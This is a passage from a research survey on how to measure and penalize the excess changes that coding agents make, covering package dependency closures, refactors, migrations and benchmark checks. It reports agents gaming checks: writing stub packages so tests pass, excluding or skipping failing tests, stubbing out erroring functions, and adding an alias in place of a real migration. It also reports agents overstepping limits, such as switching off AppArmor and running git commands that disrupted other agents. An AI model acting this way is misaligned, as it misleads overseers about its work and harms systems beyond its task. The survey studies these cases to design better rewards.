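Counting commands makes the isolated install look worst, although it is the safest of the three. Counting packages ties it with the system-wide install and makes turning off the certificate checks look best. Only the last column separates them sensibly. The user can undo the isolated install by deleting one folder, whereas a system-wide install may replace a package version that another program relies on. Recent versions of Debian and Ubuntu make pip refuse system-wide installs unless the user adds the --break-system-packages option.

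*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records a real case of a small but far-reaching change. The study gave 18 combinations of agent product and model 12 server administration tasks, one of which was to deploy the storage system Ceph on several machines. AppArmor limits what each program on a Linux machine may do, and two of the commands flagged in the study's audit switched it off to get past one of its rule sets. One came from Claude Opus 4.8, the only model to average a perfect score on the Ceph task, so the attempt that switched off AppArmor got full marks.

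### The dependency closure as an allowance

The dependency closure of a request is the requested packages plus everything they need, directly or indirectly. Many package managers can list it with a dry run, which installs nothing. Many projects also keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in a working install. Researchers can compute an allowance from a dry run or a lockfile.

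Let R be the packages that the task needs by name and C(R) their closure on this machine. Let B be the packages present before the run and I those present afterward, each listed with its version. Then

excess = |(I \ B) \ C(R)| + |B \ I|,

where the bars count the members of a set and the backslash means "without". The formula adds the number of new packages outside the closure to the number of old ones that the agent removed or replaced. If the task itself calls for an upgrade, the researchers leave the old version out of B.

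In an empty environment, the allowance for pandas is six packages, so the isolated install has no excess. Suppose the agent also installs a charting package that the task does not need, and this brings in seven dependencies that pandas does not. The excess is eight packages, counting the charting package itself, although the agent made only one unneeded request. If a system-wide install also replaces an old version of numpy, one of the packages that pandas needs, the excess rises by one.

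The choice between penalizing requested packages and penalizing all installed packages matters most in languages where packages have many dependencies. Vangala and Malik had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist write programs for 50 tasks in four languages. On average, there were 2.1 installed packages for each declared one in Python, 4.0 in Java and 11.4 in JavaScript. Some JavaScript projects declared three packages and ended up with more than 140. A fixed penalty per installed package would therefore make the total penalty for a typical unneeded request several times as large in JavaScript as in Python. This difference is defensible, since the extra packages are real and the agent can see them in a dry run first, but the total penalty then needs a cap.

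The closure usually includes packages that the program never uses. Vangala and Malik traced the finished programs and found that about 22% of the installed JavaScript packages were never loaded. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, reported that projects declaring three packages needed 37 on average, but for JavaScript and Java it counted the whole dependency tree, including any packages the program did not use. The allowance should still cover unused packages, because an agent normally cannot install a package without its dependencies. A trace also misses packages that the program loads only for other inputs, much as a removal test misses code that no test covers.

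The closure has to start from what the task needs. If it started from a dry run of the agent's own command, it would include anything the agent asked for, and agents often ask for too much. Vangala and Malik marked in advance the tasks that a programmer could solve with the language's standard library. The right allowance for these tasks is zero, because the standard library comes with the language, but Claude Code declared an outside package on 91.8% of them. The prompt asked for a file listing the dependencies, which may have encouraged this.

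### What a dry run leaves out

The resolver usually picks the newest compatible versions, so its list changes as developers release new ones. If the allowance permits only the versions in an old lockfile, newer versions count as excess, but if it compares only package names, it would miss a downgrade to a version with a known security flaw.

Some packages run code during installation that can change files the resolver does not track. Installing a database often starts a server that keeps running after the agent has finished. A dry run of the command that finally worked also does not show the failed installs that came before it.

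*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident that shows how much a package count can miss. An agent globally installed a command-line tool for Google Workspace. The first cleanup removed the package but missed 107 directories and a damaged index file that no longer listed 17 of the agent's original skills. A full review three days after the incident found and repaired both.

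In *InfraBench*, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked but 38.9% of those on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from two tasks, and mostly from one, where the checks covered leftover packaging files and altered scheduler limits. It is therefore weak evidence of how often agents leave things behind in general, but all 18 combinations did so at least once.

A fuller measure would compare the whole machine before and after the run. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests how agents cope with the remains of a failed attempt, counts files, installed software, configurations and running processes as part of a machine's state. A penalty for excess changes could cover the same four. Most agents train in containers, isolated systems that researchers can save and restore, which makes the comparison practical. The comparison would also pick up harmless caches and logs, which researchers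 would have to filter out.

Some setup agents already undo failed commands. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes one called Repo2Run, which prepares Python projects for testing. Repo2Run saves the container before each command that might change it and restores the saved copy if the command fails. This removes the remains of failed installs but keeps every successful one, needed or not.

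*RepoLaunch* (2026) has an agent reduce its command history to a minimal set and then run that set to check it. Any earlier installs still in the container can hide a missing step. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) avoids this by testing its instructions in a container with only basic tools. Combining these ideas gives a removal test for installs, which drops one request, rebuilds from a clean container and reruns the success check.

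### Wasted steps in SetupBench

*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) provides the best-known estimate of how much work agents waste on setup. In each of its 93 tasks, the agent starts from a bare Linux system and has to install packages, resolve dependency conflicts, set up databases or configure background services. The instructions in the benchmark's code repository, *Setup Bench*, specify a single success command that runs after the agent has finished.

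The researchers tested a coding agent called OpenHands, which succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the code repository setup tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of the database tasks. Compared with "optimal human behavior", 38% to 89% of its actions were unnecessary. If the remaining actions match what the human would do, the agent took between 1.6 and 9 times as many actions as it needed.

This measure counts actions, so it does not show how many unnecessary packages the agent installed. It may also include exploration that a person new to the project would need. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, separately records an optimal solution by a person who already understands the puzzle and the best result that people achieved on a first attempt. For an agent that has never seen the repository, the first-attempt count is the fairer baseline.

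*SetupBench* also illustrates a problem with penalizing lasting changes. Arora and colleagues describe failures in which an agent's changes to the environment did not persist, so a person who took over from the agent could not use them. An agent that sets a variable only for its own session leaves less behind than one that saves it, but the user asked for a working environment. Setup tasks require some lasting changes, so the allowance for them has to be above zero.

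An agent can alter a machine without completing the setup. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a recorded run on a *SetupBench* task in which an agent tried to build the monitoring program Prometheus. The agent alternated between installing the Go language, downloading dependencies, and changing proxy and checksum settings, and 41.9% of its environment commands failed. The attempt also failed, so any method that penalizes excess only in successful attempts would ignore the altered settings.

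### What other setup benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks of environment setup measure only whether the setup works. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) contains 994 projects that simple install scripts could not set up. For Python, it checks for imports that a code analysis tool cannot find, and for Java and Kotlin, it tries to build the project. Surplus packages and leftover files do not affect the score.

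The Python check also accepts setups that do not work. Matter reports that the developers of SetupX, a later setup agent, found that 90% of repositories passed this check but only 38% passed when the dependencies were imported. An allowance based on a setup that passed only the weaker check could omit packages the program needs.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring an install's footprint in *Multi-Docker-Eval*. They tested two setup systems, RepoLaunch and SWE-Builder, on 334 issues from 40 repositories and recorded the size of the finished container images along with time and computation. RepoLaunch's images averaged 1.42 GB and SWE-Builder's averaged 1.01 GB. Fu and colleagues suggest that RepoLaunch handles dependencies less efficiently. But image size also includes the base system, which RepoLaunch's agent chooses itself, so the extra space may not be due to unneeded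 packages.

### Human references and changing machines

A human's recorded install is valid for one machine at one time. In the C++ tasks in Vangala and Malik's study, 28 of Claude Code's 32 first-attempt failures occurred because the program relied on a system library, such as OpenSSL, that the clean container did not have. On a developer's own machine, the same tasks might have required no installs.

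Old setups can also be hard to reconstruct. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) reports that an agent built for this purpose recovered historically correct environments for only 20–30% of repositories when it had no reference commands.

Researchers can reduce both problems by keeping only the human's requests and recomputing the closure on the current machine at the start of each run. The reference then fixes the choice of pandas, and the resolver determines its dependencies at the time of the run. During training, researchers can also freeze the available packages at one date so that every attempt in a group has the same choices.

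Recomputing the closure does not help when the agent chooses a different package for the same job. Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on each task, and the three runs never declared the same set of packages. In Python, the three runs together declared an average of 5.5 different packages, and only 0.2 of these appeared in all three lists. The lists varied so much partly because Claude Code wrote each program from scratch. In an existing project, the code already determines most of the packages. For new programs, researchers would need several human-written lists.

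### Fake packages and the sampled minimum

An estimate based on the smallest successful attempt automatically accounts for the machine and date, since every attempt in the group runs under the same conditions. It can also reveal ways to install less that the agent usually misses, such as writing a program with only the standard library.

An agent can pass the tests by writing a fake package instead of installing the real one. Matter built four small projects that each needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a private server. The agents usually tried a normal install first. When it failed, they wrote a stub, a file with the right name and just enough code for the tests to pass. SetupX with the model Qwen3.5 Plus faked the package in all 16 runs where the prompt had no rule against faking and in 15 of the 24 runs where it did. SetupX and Repo2Run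 recorded most of the fake setups as successes.

Both systems set up an ordinary control project correctly in every graded run, so the risk of faking is greatest where installation is difficult. On such a task, a single run that passes with a stub wrongly lowers the sampled minimum to zero packages. Matter's best remedy combined an explicit rule against faking with a clear way to stop and report the problem. With both, a simpler agent built for the study cheated in none of 16 runs. A sampled minimum for installs therefore needs at least a check that each required package came from a real source.

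### Budgets by place

A fixed number of packages is a poor limit. Ten would allow several unneeded packages in many Python projects but would be too few for a typical JavaScript project that declares one or two packages. A fixed limit would also go out of date whenever a package added or dropped a dependency.

Limits on where the agent makes changes are more reliable, because they don't depend on package counts or versions. In the spreadsheet task, the budget could allow the agent to install the dependency closure inside the project folder, but allow no changes to shared packages, no services left running, and no weakened security settings. This is close to an authority envelope. The limits do depend on who else uses the machine. A system-wide install harms nobody in a throwaway container, but on a shared server it can break someone else's program. If the agent trains in containers but will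 later work on people's own machines, the budget should treat the container as if other programs relied on it.

### No training experiment yet

No published experiment appears to have penalized an agent during training for installing more than its task requires. Tu and Tu penalize lasting changes above what a task allows, but they rate the level of access and do not count packages. Vangala and Malik call for training that rewards minimal, sufficient environments, but did not carry it out.

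The closest work trains agents only to make the setup succeed. Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPer*, used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to write setup scripts for Python projects. The reward is:

- −1 if the response contains no script
- 0 if the script fails
- 1 − (missing imports)/100 otherwise, but never below 0

A script that installs a hundred unneeded packages gets the full reward of 1 as long as no import is missing. Installing an extra package can raise the reward and cannot lower it unless the installation makes the script fail, so a model that is unsure whether a package is needed is better off installing it. The missing imports also include optional development tools, such as code style checkers, which a user who only wants to run the project may not need.

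The model's training also included learning from a larger model's scripts. After training, it performed about as well on *EnvBench* as Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size. To save computation, Kovrigin and colleagues had another language model predict each script's outcome instead of running it. A penalty for excess packages would probably require running the scripts, or at least the resolver, because the number of installed packages depends on the versions available that day.

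## How can the allowance for a refactor or migration be wide without being unlimited?

A package manager can list in advance what an install will add. No tool reliably lists in advance the changes needed for a refactor, which restructures code without changing what it does, or a migration, which moves a program to a new library, version or programming language. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of refactoring tasks, includes one that requires coordinated changes to 244 files of NASA's flight software. An allowance that is only a number, if large enough for that task, leaves room for many unrelated edits.

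Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a configuration key that 40 files use. A developer who once did this changed 43 files, three of them unrelated to the rename. The tests cover only 12 of the 40. In training, one attempt changes just those 12 files and passes. Another adds an alias to the code that loads the configuration, a file outside the 40. The program then accepts both names, so this attempt also passes, although every file still uses the old key. Here is the relative excess of two complete renames under the allowances that these solutions suggest:

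| Source of the allowance | Files allowed | Correct rename (40 files) | Rename plus three unrelated files (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's patch | 43 | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest success, group without the alias | 12 | 233% | 258% |
| Smallest success, group with the alias | 1 | 3,900% | 4,200% |
| Files that use the key | 40 | 0% | 7.5% |

Only the last allowance accepts the correct rename and penalizes the three unrelated edits. The smallest success is misleading because it skipped work, as false passes often do. A removal test would also be misleading, because it would count the edits in the 28 untested files as unneeded. On DeepSWE, a removal test counted about a fifth of the code units in patches as unneeded.

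If the allowance is the developer's count of 43 files, an agent can finish the rename and then edit any three other files without penalty. A list of the developer's files would expose those edits unless the agent chose the same three extra files, and a list of the 40 files that use the key would always expose them. Even a count of exactly 40 is unsafe, because an agent could update 37 of the right files and edit three unrelated ones without exceeding it.

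### Two checks for a broad task

A broad task therefore needs one check that the agent changed everything in scope and another that it changed nothing else. Let T be the set of places the task requires the agent to change, and M the set of places it did change. Then

completeness = |M ∩ T| / |T|,
stray changes = |M \ T|,

where M ∩ T means the places in both sets. For the rename, with files as the places:

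| Attempt | Files changed | Completeness | Stray files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rename | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| Complete rename plus three unrelated files | 43 | 100% | 3 |
| 37 of the 40 files plus three unrelated ones | 40 | 92.5% | 3 |
| Only the 12 tested files | 12 | 30% | 0 |
| Alias only | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Neither check is enough alone. An agent could reach full completeness by editing every file in the project, and it could avoid stray changes by doing nothing. In a reward, completeness belongs in the success check and stray changes belong in the penalty:

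R = S − λ · |M \ T|,

where S is 1 only if the tests pass and completeness is 100%. A migration across 400 files then gets an allowance of 400 files, but only those 400.

Counting individual uses of the key instead of files would also limit what the agent rewrites inside each file, but it would flag some sensible edits, such as rewrapping a line that the longer name made too long. A small margin of extra lines per file would allow such edits.

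### Finding the scope from the instruction

The two checks require a list of places. For a rename, the instruction nearly supplies one, because it names the thing to look for. Researchers could find the places by searching for the text, by following references with the tools that compilers and code editors use, or by running an automated rewrite rule and recording what it changes. Each makes different mistakes:

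| Method | May wrongly include | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | The same word with another meaning, or a changelog that should keep the old name | Names that the program assembles while it runs |
| Following references | Old code that the project keeps unchanged for compatibility | Names in text strings, documentation and configuration files |
| Rewrite rule | Code that fits the rule's pattern by coincidence | Any form of the code that the rule's author did not foresee |

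Agents can miss places even in a mechanical change. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 large refactorings that developers had carried out in real projects. One of them replaced "interface{}" with its newer equivalent, "any", throughout a Go project. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the text across 232 files and missed nothing. In another, it did not rerun the program that generates some of the project's code, so "interface{}" remained in the generated files. In one of its runs, GPT-5.2 used a rewrite rule that missed three occurrences.

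Blanket replacement can also break code. In a refactoring of the Java library Mockito, Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands on every Java file in the test folder, and the project no longer built. GPT-5.2 edited places individually, and its version built. Thillen and colleagues saw the same difference in style in their other case studies and think it helps explain why GPT-5.2 kept the tests passing on 76% of tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on only 43%. Careful editing cost more, averaging $5.17 per task compared with $3.46. A tight limit on tool calls would push agents toward blanket commands, so on broad tasks the allowance for calls should grow with the number of places to change.

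Rewrite rules do worst on migrations. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenRewrite, a widely used rule-based tool, on 228 projects that worked with Java 8 but not with Java 17. The tool could not parse 69 of them. Of all 228 projects, 54.4% compiled on Java 17 afterward, but only 7.0% passed their original tests. A rule cannot, for example, find a substitute for a library that has no compatible version. OpenRewrite is meant to save developers time, so judging it on whole migrations is harsh, but the result shows that the places a rule changes are only part of a migration's scope.

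Running the rule often reveals the remaining places that need changes. In *MigrationBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first used a program to upgrade every library to its latest major version, then had an agent repair whatever broke. This worked about as well as leaving the whole job to the agent and used the language model 11% less. An allowance could likewise cover all of the rule's changes, and only those further edits that help resolve a remaining error.

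For a training set, researchers can also compare the search results with the developer's patch. In the key rename, the comparison would flag the three unrelated files for a person to inspect. It would also reveal any file the developer changed for good reason but the search missed.

### What the benchmarks check

Benchmarks of broad changes check completeness in several ways but rarely check for stray changes:

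| Benchmark | Did the agent change everything? | Did it change anything else? |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench | A syntax check for each required edit | Not checked |
| *CodeTaste* | Rules for code that should appear or disappear, plus tests | Share of changed lines that match a rule |
| *MigrationBench* | The project builds and passes its tests on Java 17 | Checked only for the tests |
| *FreshBrew* | The same | Checked only through test coverage |

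*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 refactoring tasks for nine Python projects. Its reference solutions edit an average of 4.3 files and at most 31. An agent using GPT-4 completed 22% of the tasks, while a developer with five minutes per task completed 87%. No agent in the main experiments completed a task that required changes to more than six files. These results are useful mainly for showing how quickly agents have improved, since several agents in *CodeTaste* successfully changed more than 200 files. A patch that made all the required edits and also rewrote half the project would still have passed *RefactorBench*.

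#### Measuring both in *CodeTaste*

The refactorings in *CodeTaste* are much larger, changing an average of 92 files and 2,605 lines. For each, a language model wrote patterns that should appear in the finished code and patterns that should no longer appear, about 81 in all. The model did not see the developer's patch, but a program kept only the patterns that the developer's version satisfied. Completeness is the share of patterns an attempt satisfies. Precision is the share of its changed lines that match some pattern. With detailed instructions, the results were:

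| Author of the change | Completeness | Tests pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.0% | 76% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70.4% | 47% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 43% | 50.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 62.8% | 49% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 36.4% | 30% | 47.3% |
| Developers | 100% | 100% | 48.5% |

By this measure, more than half of the lines that developers changed were stray. Most of these lines were probably part of the work, since the patterns cover only the typical traces of a refactoring, not every line it needs. A penalty on all unmatched lines would therefore punish a perfect copy of the developer's patch. Researchers could instead penalize an agent only when its precision falls below the developer's on the same task.

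The agents' precision was close to the developers', which Thillen and colleagues take to suggest that agents with clear instructions can stay within scope. This evidence is indirect, because two patches can have the same precision even if the unmatched lines are necessary supporting changes in one and unrelated changes in the other.

Completeness can also miss large differences in how much an agent changed, because a pattern that should appear counts as satisfied once it appears anywhere. In one task, developers changed 51 files to standardize the names of page addresses in Bytebase, a web application. Sonnet 4.5 changed 43 files and GPT-5.2 changed 87, yet both scored 100%.

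Something like the alias from the key rename has also happened in a real project. Developers of Amazon's command-line tool had replaced an outside testing package with Python's built-in equivalent in 178 test files. Asked only to "Update test mocking dependencies", GPT-5.2 added a small compatibility file that made the old imports work and left all 178 files unchanged. The patterns gave it a completeness of 3.1%. That score was fairer than the one for Sonnet 4.5, which updated 144 of the files but scored only 15.6%, mainly because it imported the built-in package directly instead of through the project's own shared file. Thillen and colleagues call the 15.6% "a bit harsh". A completeness check should accept any form of the new code that the instruction permits.

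#### How wide is a migration?

*MigrationBench* contains 5,102 Java 8 projects, including a harder subset of 300, and defines success in two ways. In a minimal migration, the project builds and passes its tests on Java 17, its test methods all keep their names, and at least as many tests run as before. A maximal migration also moves the project's libraries to their latest major versions. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a minimal migration on 71.7% of the 300 projects and a maximal one on 53.3%.

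The instruction "migrate to Java 17" fits both the narrow and the wide definition. Upgrading a library that already works on Java 17 is excess under the narrow definition but required under the wide one. An agent told only to make the build pass met the wide definition on 46 of the 300 projects. The same tests pass with or without the library upgrade, so the task writer has to choose the definition.

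*FreshBrew* addresses a different problem, which is that an agent can make a migration pass by removing whatever fails, often with a tiny edit. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the build file to exclude the two tests that failed. In another, GPT-4.1 made a failing test skip itself on newer versions of Java. A penalty on changed lines would favor such edits over a real repair. *FreshBrew* therefore requires that the share of code lines the tests execute fall by no more than five percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, passed the tests on 63.2% of projects but also met the coverage requirement on only 52.3%, so about one in six of its passing migrations failed that requirement.

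The limit comes from a review of 50 migration attempts. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop of more than five points came from an attempt to cheat. Many cheating attempts also kept the drop below five points, so the check catches only the larger drops.

Some benchmarks from 2026 test whether the migration took place. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) contains 20 migrations of whole repositories. Agents can pass its behavior tests by copying the original implementation, so it starts with an audit of whether the agent really migrated the code, followed by fixed tests and then further tests written by six other agents. Of 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Most runs attempted the migration but broke some of the program's behavior.

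Both checks are easier to build for deletion than for other types of broad change. *RepoClean* (2026) creates 200 tasks by putting obsolete code back into existing projects. It measures how much of that code an agent removes and uses tests to detect damage to the rest. The paper also describes CanItDelete, a benchmark that explicitly checks that the requested deletion is complete and that other code survives. However, CanItDelete gives the agent the file to edit, so it does not test whether the agent can work out the scope of the deletion.

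### When nearly the whole program is in scope

In May 2026, Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. The work took 11 days, and the final change added just over a million lines. A limit on files or lines would have been pointless, since every Zig file had to change.

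The port still had limits, but on other parts of the footprint:

| Part of the footprint | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zig files to translate | All 1,448 | The agents translated them all |
| Tests skipped or deleted | None | None |
| Changes in behavior | As few as possible | 19 known regressions, all since fixed |
| Version control commands | Only those that commit a specific file | Before this rule, agents disrupted each other's work |
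| Memory and processor use during tests | Caps set through the operating system | The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times |

The rule on version control came about two minutes into the main run. One agent had set aside all uncommitted changes in the shared folder, another had restored them, and a third had reset the folder to its last saved state. None of these commands was part of translating a file, and each affected other agents' files. They were clearly excessive, although they would not appear in the finished patch.

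The agents also did too little in places. When Sumner asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. They also wrote workarounds with long comments defending them. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within hours. However, one placeholder value of 64 remained where the original program used 2,048. It lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. All of the test suite's more than one million checks passed with the placeholder.

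Sumner wanted the Rust version to look like a direct translation and left most restructuring for later, so a thorough redesign would have been excess during the port, though it may be welcome afterward. But he also had the agents split the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, mainly to make compiling faster. The change of language didn't require this split. It was legitimate because the project's owner had asked for it, which neither the tests nor a comparison with the old code could have shown.

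A whole-program task can have an unlimited allowance for translated lines, none for deleted tests, and almost none for changed behavior or effects on other people's work. Checking behavior takes the most effort. Sumner had a large test suite that did not depend on the programming language, but many projects don't have one.

### When the instruction leaves the scope open

Thillen and colleagues also gave the agents much vaguer instructions, averaging 38 characters instead of 1,921. The best combined score for completeness and passing tests fell from 69.6% to 7.9%, and precision fell from around 50% to between 8% and 17%. For the Bytebase task, the instruction was "Refactor routing system". Sonnet 4.5 reorganized the server code, while the developers had renamed addresses in the browser code.

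These scores measure agreement with what one group of developers chose to do. The instruction didn't rule out the server, so an allowance based on the developers' files would count all the work from a reasonable interpretation as stray. Researchers should either train on instructions that specify the scope or let the agent ask about it.

One small experiment tested whether agents do ask. The task was to add a priority level, "expedite", to a program whose returns and warehouse queues used the same function to interpret priorities. An agent could add the level for the returns queue alone or in the shared function, which would also change the warehouse queue. When the ticket and the project's documents made clear where the change belonged, agents chose correctly in all 18 runs. When nothing made this clear, they stopped and asked in five of nine runs. In the other four they went ahead, twice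 changing only the returns queue and twice changing the shared function, and every available test passed. The experiment used a single invented scenario, and its prompt told agents to ask about important ambiguities, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

A penalty on changed files would probably favor the local change here, since it affects less of the program. But the local change is wrong if the new level is meant for every queue, because it duplicates a rule and leaves the shared function out of date. When a ticket leaves the scope open like this, the reward should favor asking the user first, and the allowance should accept whichever change the user chooses. Training would also need tickets that specify the scope, or the agent could learn to ask every time.

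### Plans, stages and requests for more

An allowance can also start small and grow during the task. For example, the agent can propose a plan, which becomes the list of permitted changes once someone approves it. *CodeTaste* provides some evidence about the planning step. With the vague instructions, GPT-5.2's combined score rose from 7.9% to 15.1% when it wrote a plan first and then carried it out in a fresh session. Planning helped the agent recognize that the task was broad, and its patches grew from 632 to 1,672 changed lines, but precision slipped from 16.7% to 15.0%.

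A third version simulated approval by having each agent write several plans and a language model with access to the developers' refactoring pick the closest one. GPT-5.2's score rose to 20.6%, but Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.1%, slightly below its result with a single plan. An approver who knows what they want can help only if one of the plans contains it. The simulated approver also had more information than most users, who may not know which files a refactoring should affect.

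Bun's port began with a more thorough version of this. Sumner spent about three hours agreeing with Claude on how to translate each common pattern, had other agents review the resulting guide, and then tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Estimating an allowance with a trial like this takes little work. If the three files need changes the guide doesn't mention, the plan is probably too narrow for the rest.

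A plan can also prove too small once the work is under way. *CodeMeepo* (2026) describes a system that migrates programs in stages. At the end of each stage, it reruns the checks from all earlier stages, and it reopens the plan when the new program behaves differently from the old one. For one program already in regular use, comparing the old and new versions added four stages to the original plan. The migrated version passed all 105 tests, compared with 53 for a rival system. A budget fixed from the original plan would not have covered the added stages.

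Stages should not be too short. Gautam and colleagues found that many refactorings have to pass through a broken state; for example, renaming a function breaks the code until the agent has updated every call to it. Agent products that rejected any edit causing an error hindered these refactorings. A limit on stray changes is likewise better applied at the end of a stage, when the agent has had a chance to undo temporary changes, than after each edit.

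It also helps to show the agent what it has changed so far. When Gautam and colleagues added a running summary of earlier edits to the prompt, the agent solved an average of 43.9% more tasks. The agent can use this record to see which places it still has to change. The record seems more useful than a count of remaining calls, which did little to keep agents within budget in the experiments described earlier.

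Finally, the agent can ask for more files partway through. Having a person approve every request is unlikely to be much of a safeguard, since users accept nearly all permission prompts. For many refactorings, a program could decide instead. In the key rename, the program could add a file to the allowance whenever the agent shows that the file contains the old key, and pass only the other requests to the user.

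Compiler errors could serve as evidence in the same way. After the agents separated Bun's parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. But an agent that is penalized for stray changes could exploit this rule by breaking a function that 200 files use, which would give it permission to edit all 200. The allowance should therefore cover only errors that the requested change has to cause. To identify them, a program could make only that change in a clean copy of the project, for example by renaming the key where it is defined, and record what breaks. This would work for renames and library upgrades, where the first step is clear. In a redesign, the agent chooses the first step, so someone would have to approve it before the resulting errors could justify further edits.
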